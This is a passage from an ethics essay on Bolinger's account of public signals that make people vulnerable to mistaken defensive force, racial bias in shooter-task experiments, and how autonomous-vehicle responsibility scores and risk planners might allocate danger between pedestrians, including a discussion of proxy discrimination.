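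2. She has no undermining evidence. A person in a red polo shirt and khakis in a Target store looks like an employee, but not if he is also carrying bags from several other shops.
3. The signal meets the publicity condition: everyone in the community knows that the behaviour makes a person vulnerable to defensive harm.
4. The signal meets the burdens condition: every member of the community can typically avoid the behaviour without undue cost.
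5. The force would be necessary and proportionate if the threat were real.

If all these conditions hold, the person who gave the signal has no right against the mistaken force. Bolinger calls him "vulnerable" rather than "liable" because he may be blameless and may still be permitted to defend himself. A defender who acts on any other kind of evidence is fully responsible if she turns out to be wrong.

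A signal must also carry information. If people often behave in a certain way without being dangerous, the behaviour gradually stops meaning anything.

### Clothing, dialect and neighbourhood

Some clothing, such as a ski mask in a bank, can pass these tests, because people know not to wear it there and lose nothing by taking it off. A hooded sweatshirt is just as easy to take off, but Bolinger considers more than effort. Always wearing a suit instead of jeans and a hoodie, or speaking General American English instead of Black English Vernacular, would mean giving up part of a common Black working-class culture. People may choose to do that, but others cannot demand that they sacrifice a harmless identity to make strangers feel safe.

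Being Black in a mostly white neighbourhood is more clearly unacceptable as a sign of liability. A Black person could avoid giving that signal only by staying out of places that other people use freely. Local crime statistics do not justify using it, even if they are accurate. Where one group commits more muggings because past injustice has left it poorer, using the statistics to demand extra caution from its members burdens them a second time. Bolinger concludes that they are less obliged than others to accept such burdens.

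Nervousness is another poor signal. Page (2023) points out in *Defensive Killing by Police* that an armed officer who keeps scanning a person's hands can make a harmless person fidget or answer strangely. Black men who are aware of the stereotype that they are violent are particularly likely to appear nervous, so the officer's suspicion helps produce the behaviour that seems to confirm it. Training may not solve this. In one experiment Page cites, experienced officers were no better than psychology students at telling whether a man entering a courthouse had a concealed weapon, and they were more likely to say that he did.

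### The weapon-identification experiments

Bolinger relies partly on *The Police Officer's Dilemma*, a 2002 paper by Correll, Park and colleagues, to show that Dollars's error is common. The researchers built a simple video game in which a Black or white man suddenly appeared against a background such as a park or a train station, holding either a gun or a harmless object (a can, camera, phone or wallet). Players had to press "shoot" or "don't shoot" as fast as they could. The 80 trials were divided equally among the four combinations of race and object. Players lost 20 points for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for failing to shoot an armed one.

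In the first study, 40 students had 850 milliseconds to respond and made few errors, so the researchers compared response times. In the second, other students had 630 milliseconds, and the researchers compared errors by the 39 who responded in time on enough trials.

| Target | Average time for correct responses, first study | Errors per 20 trials, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Armed Black man | 544 ms | 1.48 |
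| Armed white man | 554 ms | 2.46 |
| Unarmed Black man | 634 ms | 3.29 |
| Unarmed white man | 623 ms | 2.40 |

Players could tell guns from other objects equally well whatever the man's race, but they needed less certainty before shooting a Black man. Better eyesight or a better camera would not remove this kind of bias.

The figures above for the second study leave out six confusing images that caused unusually many errors. When Correll and colleagues put them back, the difference between unarmed Black and white men was no longer statistically significant, although the other main results held.

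In a third study, of 45 students, the bias did not vary with measures of personal prejudice, but it was stronger in students who thought American culture stereotypes Black people as violent, with a correlation of 0.37. In a fourth, 25 Black and 21 white adults in Denver showed about the same amount of bias. Correll and colleagues infer that knowing the stereotype may be enough to produce the bias, even in people who reject it.

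Later experiments had mixed results, but a combined analysis supports the main findings. According to Pacific Standard's *Many Are Quicker to Shoot If the Target Is Black*, psychologists Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin combined 42 studies and found that participants were quicker to shoot armed Black targets, slower to decide against shooting unarmed ones, and more willing to shoot Black targets in general.

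The evidence about police officers is mixed. *Pulling away from the trigger* (Burd, Burrow and Guyll, 2024) describes earlier work in which officers showed racial bias in their speed but not their accuracy. *The Reverse Racism Effect* (James, James and Vila, 2016) argues that pressing buttons reveals little about what officers do in the field, and reports tests of 80 patrol officers in realistic simulators. The officers were less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed white ones, according to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, which also notes that researchers published a rejoinder in 2017. *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* (Stelter, Essien and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 208 German officers and 237 civilians with a version of the original game. Both groups showed a similar bias against men they perceived as Arab.

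So race can affect split-second judgements about ambiguous objects, but the button-pressing experiments do not show how often it leads police officers to shoot unarmed people. Bolinger's verdict on ATM does not depend on how often this happens, because even if Dollars saw clearly and weighed accurate statistics without bias, she would still be holding Avon's race against him.

### Racial bias and the "reasonable person" in law

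The experiments also create a problem for the law of self-defence. In the United States, a defendant's belief about the threat must be one that a reasonable person would have held. In England, an honest belief is enough, but a jury may consider whether the belief was reasonable when deciding whether it was honest. Holroyd and Picinali's *Implicit Bias, Self-Defence, and the Reasonable Person* discusses a man on public transport. Two young Black men approach him and repeatedly demand money. He has been mugged before and believes he is about to die. He shoots and kills one of them.

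If the law defines a reasonable person as an ordinary one, it will treat any bias that ordinary people share as reasonable. But defining a reasonable person as unbiased may lead it to convict someone for a distortion in his perception that he did not know about and never endorsed. Holroyd and Picinali find both results unacceptable and doubt that any wording of the defence can avoid both in a society with racist structures.

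Bolinger's norm reduces this difficulty because it depends on what the other person did rather than on how a typical observer would have felt. An observer can still misperceive the signal, as Dollars did when she thought she saw a gun.

### Extending the norm to traffic

Bolinger does not discuss traffic, and applying her norm there extends it considerably. Her norm allows a defender to assume from a signal that someone is attacking her. A vehicle's software would instead be allowed to assume that someone is responsible for a danger and should bear more of an unavoidable risk. Ana threatens nobody, and the vehicle is choosing between two other people.

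The argument for a shared rule still applies, though. Suppose each manufacturer chose its own signs of responsibility, and a vehicle's occupants bore some of the risk whenever no pedestrian was responsible. A company whose software readily classified pedestrians as responsible would protect its customers better than a more careful competitor would, just as defenders who are quick to act are safer than cautious ones. Whatever signs were chosen, a vehicle would still not be permitted to hit someone it could avoid by braking, because the harm must be necessary.

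Crossing on red is the best candidate for a sign of liability, because most people can easily wait for the light. But only stepping off the kerb after the light has turned red should count. The man with the walking frame may still be in the road when the light changes, and he could avoid that only by giving up crossing roads. If the vehicle arrives after he has set out, its sensors have not recorded when he stepped off, so the software must not assume that he is responsible. Stepping off on red also cannot count at a crossing that has no sound or vibration to tell a blind person when the light is red.

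Even then, crossing on red does not yet meet the publicity condition. People know that it is dangerous, but that differs from knowing that a vehicle may leave them at risk to spare someone else. A government would have to openly adopt and explain the rule before manufacturers could rely on it.

Crossing away from a marked crossing is much less suitable. Some places forbid it, others allow it, and on quiet streets almost everyone does it. How hard it is to avoid also varies. A healthy adult can easily walk twenty metres to a crossing, but a detour of half a kilometre is a lot to ask of someone who walks with pain. A government could limit the signal to people who cross within a short distance of a working crossing. Pedestrians would then have to judge that distance, and Bolinger notes that signals become less efficient the more finely they are divided.

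Walking in a road without a pavement should not be treated as a sign of liability. People who live along the road can avoid it only by giving up walking, and because careful and careless people both do it, it is almost no evidence of responsibility.

People run to catch a bus, to escape an attacker or to get out of a vehicle's way, so observers have to interpret why someone is running, which leaves room for stereotypes. Correll and colleagues cite a 1976 experiment in which people saw a light push as more violent when a Black person gave it. A runner's race could similarly affect whether people judge the runner to be reckless or just late.

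### Ferzan on misleading appearances

In *The Bluff*, Ferzan (2017) offers a rival explanation of cases like Stalker. She argues that a person who culpably makes someone else believe he has forfeited a right really does forfeit it. An insincere promise still counts as a promise, and a bluffer who makes an insincere threat likewise forfeits his rights to the same extent as someone who makes a real one. He forfeits them only in relation to people who believe the threat because of what he did.

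Alex culpably frightened Dahlia, so on both accounts she did not wrong him. The accounts can differ about Aston. If it never occurred to him that he might frighten Dodge, he was at most negligent, which is not enough for Ferzan. Bolinger holds that Aston is vulnerable anyway, because he should have noticed the risk.

Ferzan's account fits one kind of behaviour in traffic well. A teenager might pretend to jump in front of self-driving cars because he enjoys making them brake. If a car can no longer avoid both him and a cyclist, his bluff should count against him as much as a real jump would, assuming that a software prediction can stand in for a belief. But most people who cross on red are not bluffing. Ana really is in the road, and the vehicle's software cannot determine whether she was reckless, distracted or confused.

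A culpability test would treat those people differently, which seems fairer, but software cannot apply it. Software can apply Bolinger's test because it concerns only what an observer can see, but the test exposes the distracted pedestrian to extra risk along with the reckless one. One way to limit this unfairness is to base the extra share of risk on the least culpable people who commonly give the signal, though the signal would then often have little effect. With the weights used earlier, for example, the vehicle swerves toward Ben if Ana's lapse was trivial.

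### When a cheap signal is expensive to avoid

Suppose a villain threatens to kill a man's family unless he signals aggression. Bolinger calls the man terribly unlucky, but accepts that he is vulnerable to a mistake by a defender who knows nothing about the villain. The behaviour is typically easy for him to avoid, and he could not have objected to the rule beforehand. If the rule made an exception for every hidden reason, nobody could tell when it applied.

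In traffic, the equivalent is a woman who crosses on red to escape an attacker. If the vehicle's cameras pick up the man chasing her, the software has undermining evidence and must not treat her crossing as a sign of liability. If he is out of view, Bolinger's norm leaves her with the extra risk, even though she is not liable on Kauppinen's principles. She would also have no claim to compensation, since Bolinger thinks a reasonable mistake wrongs no one.

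That last result seems too harsh. The woman did nothing wrong, and a manufacturer can pay her without making the rule harder to apply. *Mistaken Defense and the Unbundling of Rights* (Clark, 2025) separates losing a right from losing what usually comes with it, such as standing to complain or claim compensation. Given that distinction, the vehicle might be permitted to go straight while the woman keeps her claim to compensation.

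The burdens condition gives more protection to people for whom avoiding a behaviour is regularly a heavy burden. It requires that every member of the community, not just most, can typically avoid the behaviour. If a wheelchair user has to travel in the road every day because the kerbs on her route have no ramps, being in that road cannot be a signal, however easily her neighbours could stay on the pavement.

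Read literally, however, the condition may rule out every signal. Some members of the community, such as small children and people with advanced dementia, cannot reliably avoid crossing on red. Bolinger often speaks of responsible agency, so she could apply the condition only to people who can follow the rule. The software would then have to treat visible signs of childhood or confusion as undermining evidence, and it would sometimes miss them.

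### Does software need simple signals?

Bolinger defends simple signals partly because people are slow and easily overwhelmed. A frightened person cannot weigh every possibility, so she needs a short list of things to look for. A vehicle's computer does not need such a list, because it can combine a pedestrian's speed, posture, direction of gaze and distance from the kerb many times a second. It might therefore identify responsible people more accurately than any short list could. Limiting it to one or two signals would waste this ability and put more risk on people like Ben.

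This objection removes one reason for simple signals but leaves the others. If people's exposure to harm is to depend on their choices, they must be able to predict what will expose them to it. Alishan had no way to know that shaking hands would expose him to force. That would be true even if Dignitary had reasoned perfectly, since a perfect reasoner with her evidence would also have concluded that he was probably an assassin. Similarly, a pedestrian can learn that stepping out on red will count against her, but not how a neural network combines hundreds of features, especially if the next update changes them.

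The software's abilities should instead raise the standard of evidence for it. A person in an alley may have no chance to find out more, but a vehicle that has tracked a pedestrian for ten seconds can check whether he set out on green, whether someone pushed him and whether the light is working. Once a manufacturer can easily make such checks, it is unfair to rely on the public signal without them. The software could then excuse someone on any evidence, but hold someone responsible only on the basis of a public signal.

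Ben might object that this protects Ana at his expense. When the software detects a reason to excuse her, the vehicle goes back to minimising total harm and may swerve at him, which he could not have predicted either. But swerving at him would not imply that he had lost a right. It could be justified only as the lesser evil, and on the usual view Ben would then be owed compensation.

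## How software estimates who created a danger

A public signal such as stepping off the kerb on red gives a yes or no answer, but a planner that adjusts risk to a person's degree of responsibility needs a responsibility score, a number for that person's share of responsibility for a danger. Engineers have proposed several ways to calculate this score. Some compare people's movements with traffic rules, others measure how much one person restricts what another can do, and others fit a model to examples of driving. The methods use much the same inputs: positions, speeds and directions, sometimes with a map. But each defines responsibility differently, and not always as having created the danger.

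### Traffic rules and reachable positions

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017, prescribes a "proper response" for each vehicle in each traffic situation. Crashes would be rare if every vehicle followed the rules. After a crash, any vehicle that departed from its proper response is responsible.

For one car following another, the main rule is a minimum gap:

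d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear driver's response time. Before its driver responds, the rear car might accelerate at a rate of up to a, and it must then brake at a rate of at least b_min. The front car might brake at a rate of up to b_max. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last term subtracts the distance the front car needs.

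Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, the response time is one second, a is 2 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². The minimum gap is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. If b_min is 6 m/s² instead, the gap falls to about 36 metres. Someone has to choose these figures, so the formula is less objective than it looks. A driver who follows at 45 metres, for example, breaks the rule under the first braking assumption but not the second.

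Geisslinger and colleagues use a more general test of whether road users obey traffic rules. For each road user, their software calculates a reachable set, the area the person could physically reach by a given moment while following the rules. If a predicted collision lies inside this set, the person is not responsible for it as far as traffic rules are concerned. If it lies outside, the person either cannot get there at all or can do so only by breaking a rule, and is responsible in the second case.

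Ana's lawful set stops at the kerb because her light is red, so any collision in the road counts against her. For the man with the walking frame, the result depends on how programmers write the rule. If nobody may be in the road on red, he is outside his set. If people may finish a crossing they began on green, his set covers the rest of his path.

### Restricting what other people can do

In *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025) measure causal responsibility by how much one person's movement reduces the movements open to another.

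The calculation covers a short window of time. The software takes all the accelerations available to person B, in every direction and at every strength, and divides them into small blocks. A block is feasible if nothing in it leads to a collision, given what everyone else is doing. The combined size of the feasible blocks is V. The software then repeats the calculation with one change: person A makes the move that people would normally expect, and not the one that A actually made. A's score with respect to B is

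(V_expected − V_actual) / V_expected,

with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. The software cuts off the result at −1 and 1. A score of 1 means that A left B no way to avoid a collision. A negative score means that A gave B more room than expected.

In one example, a robot cuts across in front of a pedestrian, who slows down. The robot leaves the pedestrian 30% fewer feasible movements than it would have by holding a steady course, so it scores 0.3. The pedestrian leaves the robot 10% more feasible movements and scores −0.1. Less intuitively, when two paths cross, an agent that speeds up can score −0.2 because it clears the crossing sooner, while one that slows down scores 0.1 because it stays in the way. George and colleagues consider such results an advantage over Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which can hold a driver responsible for departing from the proper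 response even when doing so helped someone.

The score depends heavily on the expected move, because anyone who makes that move scores 0 by definition. In most of the examples, the expected move is to continue at the same speed and in the same direction. Ana then scores 0 once she is walking steadily across the road, whatever the colour of the light. She scores above 0 only if the window begins while she is still on the kerb, or if programmers make staying out of the road the expected move. A measure of causation therefore needs a rule about how people ought to behave. George and colleagues show this with three pedestrians who meet head-on and step aside for one another. All three score as courteous if the norm is to keep going straight, but some score as assertive if the norm is for everyone to move left. The researchers describe the design of acceptable expected moves as an open challenge.

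The measure also fails for some groups. If two agents close in on a third who is standing between them, the third cannot avoid a collision, but each of the other two scores 0 because the collision would have happened without that agent's contribution. The students in Kauppinen's Reckless case could each score 0 for the same reason, if any two of them would have blocked Ricky's lane as completely as all three did. George and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that such cases call for a measure of group responsibility. They add that their calculation is too slow to be ideal for real-time use, and suggest using it to train faster models.

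### Who usually gives way

Another approach is to learn from what drivers do. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that drivers share the work of avoiding a crash unequally. For example, a driver generally does more to avoid the car in front than to avoid the car behind.

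Their model uses a control barrier function, a formula whose value is positive while the vehicles are safely apart and falls to zero at the edge of danger. To stay safe, the vehicles must together keep this value from falling too fast. The model divides that task equally among them, then adjusts each share by an amount γ, which is positive for a vehicle that must do more and negative for one that may do less. The adjustments must add up to at least zero so that the vehicles complete the whole task. The software looks for the smallest adjustments that fit recordings of human driving. Cosner and colleagues point out that this is difficult because a recording shows what a driver did, but not whether he wanted to do it or had to in order to avoid a crash.

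Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, define responsibility as a person's willingness to depart from the movement he or she would prefer in order to keep everyone safe. Each driver i has a weight γ_i between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. The model assumes that drivers avoid a collision in the way that minimises

Σ γ_i × (actual control − desired control)²,

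where "control" means acceleration or steering. A high weight makes it costly for a driver to depart from his preference, so he gives way less. A high γ therefore means less responsibility, which is the reverse of the 2023 model.

Suppose two drivers have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and must change their accelerations by a total of 5 m/s² to avoid a crash. If we ignore some minor terms in the model, the optimal division is 1 m/s² for the first driver and 4 m/s² for the second. The software works backwards, inferring the weights by comparing what each driver did with an estimate of what that driver wanted to do. In this study, the researchers wrote the estimate by hand, using simple assumptions, for example that a driver who is ahead wants to speed up.

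The data came from pairs of people in a driving simulator who had to swap lanes within a short distance, with no rule about who should go first. When a faster car came from behind, the slower car tended to yield, so the model assigned the slower driver more responsibility for safety. The result was much the same on the full set of recordings, which Remy and colleagues attribute to a bias in the data toward faster cars overtaking. When the cars started side by side at the same speed, sometimes one driver yielded and sometimes the other, and the model assigned them equal responsibility wherever they were on the road.

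These scores show who usually gives way, which is different from who should. If fast drivers force their way through and slower drivers brake to prevent a crash, the model will assign most of the responsibility to the slower drivers. A planner that treated this as responsibility for the danger would direct extra risk toward the drivers who had been preventing crashes. More recordings would not solve the problem, because the model would only learn the same habit more accurately. A model trained on recordings from a crossing where cars rarely stop would assign pedestrians the responsibility for waiting, even if the law gives them priority.

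In April 2026, Remy, Chang and Leung improved the method in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* by replacing the single set of weights with a range of possible weights and their probabilities. This suits situations where either driver might yield. They used five minutes of drone recordings from one junction, about 30,000 data points. In one sequence, the model came to assign more responsibility to a car that had reached the junction after another, as most people would expect.

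Nobody can check such scores directly, because the recordings contain no correct answers about responsibility. Remy and colleagues instead tested whether the scores helped to predict the cars' paths over the next second. The average error was between 0.18 and 0.22 metres, depending on the version, compared with 0.41 metres when they simply assumed that all drivers did what they wanted. A model that predicted the drivers' controls directly, without responsibility scores, did better, with an error of 0.14 metres. The scores therefore reflect something about how people drive, but predicting paths accurately is not evidence of judging moral responsibility accurately. The researchers left pedestrians, cyclists and road signs to future work, so this version could not give Ana a score or take account of her red light.

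### Avoidable risk

*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a system from November 2026 that comes closer to the idea of creating a danger. The researchers trained groups of automated vehicles by trial and error in a simulator, rather than on recorded driving, to merge onto a main road among simulated human drivers.

In CARGO, a vehicle is responsible for risk that it could have avoided by acting more safely. For each possible action, the software generates eight possible futures for every automated vehicle that the action might affect, and averages the costs of the worst two. It compares the result for the action the vehicle took with the result expected under a safer policy, which favours lower-risk actions but stays fairly close to how the vehicle already drives. At each moment, vehicle k's responsibility is the sum, over every vehicle j that it affects, of

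influence of k on j × max(0, risk to j from k's action − risk to j under the safer policy).

The vehicles that k affects include k itself, with an influence of 1. If k's action gives another vehicle a risk of 0.5 and the safer policy would give it 0.3, the avoidable part is 0.2. Negative differences count as zero, so a vehicle cannot offset the danger it causes to one driver by helping another.

The score then determines how strongly the training corrects each vehicle. In heavy traffic, vehicles trained this way completed their merges in 31% of test runs, compared with 13% when the researchers assigned responsibility equally. Crashes fell from 6.67% to 4.67% of runs, but that difference is small compared with the variation between repeated trials. Identifying which vehicle caused avoidable risk seems useful for training, at least in this simulator.

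CARGO would not help a vehicle choose between Ana and Ben. Teng and colleagues calculate responsibility only during training, and only for the automated vehicles they control. They treat human drivers as part of the environment, and the trained vehicles drive without the calculation. A developer can use CARGO to find out which vehicle's behaviour to correct, which is much less troubling than using responsibility to decide whom to endanger.

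### A planner that discounts risk

Geisslinger and colleagues do use responsibility to decide how to distribute risk. When their planner has at least one fully valid path, it adds together costs for risk, comfort and mobility, meaning how quickly the vehicle reaches its destination. When it has none, it considers risk alone. The risk cost of a path is

J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R,

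where each w is a weight. The four terms are:

- J_B: the average of everyone's risks.
- J_E: the average difference in risk between each pair of people.
- J_M: the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1. Harm lies between 0 and 1, so a higher power reduces this term.
- J_R: the sum of each person's risk multiplied by his or her responsibility score, r.

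The score r is at least 0 and less than 1. The responsibility term has a minus sign and the same weight as the average, so it is meant to cancel part of a responsible person's risk. If r is 0.3, the planner should count only 70% of that person's risk in the average.

Geisslinger and colleagues derive r from three sources. The first is traffic violations, which the software detects with reachable sets. The second is how much room a road user has to manoeuvre, so a driver who runs into the car in front is responsible for the collision. The third is vehicle type, with every motorised road user getting a small r that depends on the vehicle's mass, because heavy and fast vehicles bring far more risk into traffic than pedestrians and cyclists do.

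This last source does not depend on how anyone behaves on the road, so a lorry driver has an r above 0 even if she drives perfectly. Kauppinen might accept this, since he thinks even careful drivers are slightly liable for choosing to drive. But a vehicle's mass is a poor measure of that choice. A disabled driver who needs a heavy van with a wheelchair lift would have a higher r than someone who drives a small car for fun. If the planner gave a bus a higher r because of its mass, it would also discount the risk to the passengers, who are not driving.

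Geisslinger and colleagues say that the size of r would depend on the kind and severity of the violation. They do not say how large it should be for any particular violation, and they leave the details to future research.

### How r changes the choice between Ana and Ben

The missing number can determine who bears the risk. This example counts only the average risk and the responsibility term, both divided by the number of people, and sets Ben's r to 0. If r is Ana's score, the total is [0.30(1 − r) + 0.02] / 2 for going straight and [0.02(1 − r) + 0.20] / 2 for swerving.

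| Ana's r | Go straight | Swerve | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.160 | 0.110 | Swerve |
| 0.2 | 0.130 | 0.108 | Swerve |
| 0.5 | 0.085 | 0.105 | Go straight |
| 0.9 | 0.025 | 0.101 | Go straight |

The vehicle goes straight once r exceeds about 0.36. This matches the earlier threshold weight of 0.64, because discounting Ana's risk by r gives it a weight of 1 − r.

The other terms can cancel this effect. In their simulations, Geisslinger and colleagues gave every principle equal weight. With those weights, J_E would add 0.28 to the total for going straight and 0.18 to the total for swerving. J_M makes no difference, because the injuries are equally severe. Swerving then has the lower total for every permitted value of r, so the vehicle steers toward Ben however reckless Ana was. This happens because r reduces only Ana's contribution to the average, while the inequality between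 her risk and Ben's still counts in full. If Ana's r is 0.5, the vehicle goes straight only if w_E is less than a fifth of w_B. Anyone who wants responsibility to affect the outcome must therefore choose these weights together with r.

The formula for J_R also seems to contain a mistake. In the preprint, Geisslinger and colleagues divide J_B by the number of people but do not divide J_R. With two people, the combined cost then includes Ana's risk multiplied by 1/2 − r, which is negative when r is above 0.5. If r is 0.6, raising Ana's risk from 0.30 to 0.40 while leaving Ben's unchanged would lower the cost by 0.01. The planner would therefore rank a path higher for increasing Ana's risk, even though it reduced no one else's. With twenty people, this would happen whenever r was above 0.05, which even the small score for driving a heavy vehicle might exceed.

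Geisslinger and colleagues clearly do not intend this. They write that an r of 1 would remove all of a person's risk from the average, and that the planner never tries to increase a responsible person's risk without some benefit. Both statements are true only if J_R is also an average. The missing division is probably a mistake, but a developer who copied the formula as printed could build a vehicle that steers toward responsible people even when doing so has no benefit.

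Geisslinger and colleagues left the responsibility term out of their simulations, so the results do not show how it performs. They ran 2,000 scenarios and compared their planner with one that minimised only its own vehicle's risk and one that ignored risk. Compared with the first of these, their planner substantially lowered the highest risks to pedestrians and cyclists, with little extra risk to the vehicle itself. They omitted the responsibility term because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the vehicle. That is a good reason not to test whether the rule would make people more careful, but a weaker reason not to test how it distributes risk, since a pedestrian on a fixed path can still cross on red.

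### Causal and moral responsibility

Under Kauppinen's principles, people are liable only if they could have foreseen the danger, acted voluntarily and had a reasonable alternative. George and colleagues say their measure covers only part of this. They regard causal influence as necessary for moral responsibility, but say others must assess knowledge and motives separately. The table applies both reachable sets and George and colleagues' measure to four people in the road, assuming that the expected move is to stay off the road when the light is red.

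| Person | Liable, on Kauppinen's principles? | Outside the lawful reachable set? | Positive causal score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Woman escaping an attacker | No | Yes | Yes |
| Man shoved by the pushers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Man with the walking frame | No | Depends on the rule about finishing a crossing | Depends on the same rule |

The woman escaping an attacker had no reasonable alternative. George's measure and CARGO both compare an action with other possible actions, but only by their effect on collisions or traffic risk, not by what else would happen to the person who took them. Under both, waiting on the kerb counts as an available action for her, just as it does for Ana. George and colleagues also assume that everyone can accelerate equally hard in every direction, which is untrue of a man with a walking frame.

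The man the pushers shoved did not act voluntarily. George's model, however, treats every acceleration as the person's choice, so his stumble into the road is equivalent to a jump. The model also assumes that people stop moving when they collide, so it cannot represent one man pushing another.

A vehicle's own actions may also mislead people. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an example in which a vehicle approaches pedestrians on a pavement. There is a 0.1% chance that someone will enter the road if the vehicle keeps its speed, but a 1% chance if it slows gently, because some people may think it is letting them cross. The paper does not use a responsibility score, and tripping, not paying attention and deciding to cross affect the choice of path only through their probabilities. But if a vehicle did score responsibility,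 a person who stepped out because it had slowed should get a lower score than one who stepped out when it had not. The software could easily take this into account, since the vehicle records its own braking.

### Can software tell Reckless from Lost Runners?

Kauppinen himself raises the objection that software could not distinguish the students in Reckless from the lost marathon runners. In both cases, three people jump over a barrier and land in front of a vehicle. If the software receives only positions and speeds, its inputs can be identical in the two cases, and then any calculation, however sophisticated, must produce the same scores.

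Geisslinger and colleagues accept that software has limited information, and give the similar example of a careless pedestrian and one running for his life. They reply that a perfect solution will probably never exist, and that this should not stop developers from including ethical considerations. That is a fair reply to someone who demands perfection, but it does not show that an imperfect responsibility score is better than none. Reachable sets wrongly count against blameless people whenever they are somewhere they should not be, and these are the cases in which responsibility was supposed to improve on simply minimising harm.

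The responsibility models from 2026 still have this problem. Remy and colleagues' probabilistic model uses each road user's type, position, velocity and heading, and CARGO uses positions and velocities. Neither uses any information about what people believed.

This limitation comes from the chosen inputs, though, not from AI in general. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, could probably recognise race numbers on the runners' shirts or read a misleading course sign. A live map could show a marathon nearby. The vehicle could gather much of this evidence before anyone jumped the barrier, leaving less to process in the last half second. Remy and colleagues note that researchers already use such models to explain and reason about predicted movements, but consider that they need a lot of computation and are hard to use directly for decisions while driving.

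With this evidence, software could sometimes distinguish a marathon from students racing home after a party. It would still be guessing what the runners believed, and it might miss an attacker chasing the students. Race numbers are good evidence that people in the road made an honest mistake, but a lack of race numbers is very little evidence that they were reckless.

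## When a conduct signal is a proxy for a protected trait

A planner can assign more responsibility to a pedestrian for crossing outside a marked crosswalk without any information about race, age or disability. The planner may still put more risk on one group than on another, because people's surroundings affect where they cross.

In this example, which uses invented figures, a city has two groups, G and H, that differ in a protected trait and make the same number of trips on foot. Marked crossings are sparse on 60% of G's trips and 20% of H's. Where they are sparse, people in both groups cross outside them on 50% of trips. Elsewhere, they do so on 10%.

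| Share of each group's trips | G | H |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing away where crossings are sparse | 30% | 10% |
| Crossing away where a crossing is near | 4% | 8% |
| All trips that the signal flags | 34% | 18% |

Suppose crossing the road away from a crossing is blameless wherever crossings are sparse, because the detour would be too much to ask. Then 88% of the flags against G are wrong (30 out of 34), and so are 56% of the flags against H (10 out of 18). The signal flags G almost twice as often as H, although blameworthy crossing is twice as common in H. If the software flagged this conduct only where a crossing was near, it would flag 4% of G's trips and 8% of H's.

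Members of H make more trips where a crossing is near, so they have more chances to ignore one. Their higher figure is therefore not evidence that they are more careless.

### What counts as a proxy

Researchers disagree about what would make the signal a proxy for membership of G. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) compares their definitions and separates a feature's capacity (how well someone could use it to work out the trait) from its use (whether it affects the output). *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with face recognition. Software could probably work out people's skin colour from photographs, but not every system trained on those photographs uses skin colour to anyone's disadvantage.

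Some writers count any feature that correlates with a protected trait as a proxy. By that definition crossing away is a proxy, since G makes 65% of the flagged trips but only 50% of all trips. But almost everything correlates at least weakly with race, and the correlation varies by place. Tschantz imagines a feature that has no correlation with a trait across the world, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. A manufacturer that sells the same software in many cities would face this problem, because crossing away could be a proxy in some of them and not in others.

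In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) require both capacity and use. They look inside a program for an intermediate calculation that meets two conditions. Its result and the protected trait must predict each other, and changing the result while holding the other inputs fixed must be able to change the output. Tschantz explains the two-way requirement with a gym that has separate locker rooms for men and women. Someone's locker number reveals their sex, but their sex does not reveal the number, so the number is not a proxy. The locker room is a proxy because it and the person's sex predict each other.

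Few real features predict a trait perfectly, so Datta and colleagues measure the strength of the association between a feature X and a trait Z as

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z).

Here H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains after learning Z, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about both together. The result is 0 if X and Z are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Influence is measured as the chance that the output would change if the feature's value were replaced with that of another person chosen at random. An analyst sets a threshold for each measure, and a human judge decides whether each use of a proxy that exceeds both thresholds is acceptable.

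Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, start from a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. On their definition, a proxy is a descendant of the trait, meaning something that the trait influences directly or indirectly, that we choose to label as a proxy because we think it should not affect the decision. A system avoids proxy discrimination if

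P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

for all values p and p′ of the proxy P, where R is the decision and "do" means that someone sets P to a value instead of merely observing it. In other words, changing the proxy from outside must not change the pattern of decisions.

The counterpart of a proxy is a resolving variable, which the trait influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. Kilbertus and colleagues give the example of college admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. Once researchers adjusted for department, women had a slightly higher rate. If we accept department choice as a resolving variable, we will not object to the overall gap, but a person who thinks schools had steered women toward certain subjects might not accept it.

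In the invented city, group membership affects where people live, which affects how far they are from a crossing and so where they cross. Crossing the road away from a crossing is therefore a causal descendant of group membership. A score that uses it counts as discriminatory if we label it a proxy, but not if we label it a resolving variable. The causal graph is the same either way, so the verdict depends on a moral judgement about which label to use.

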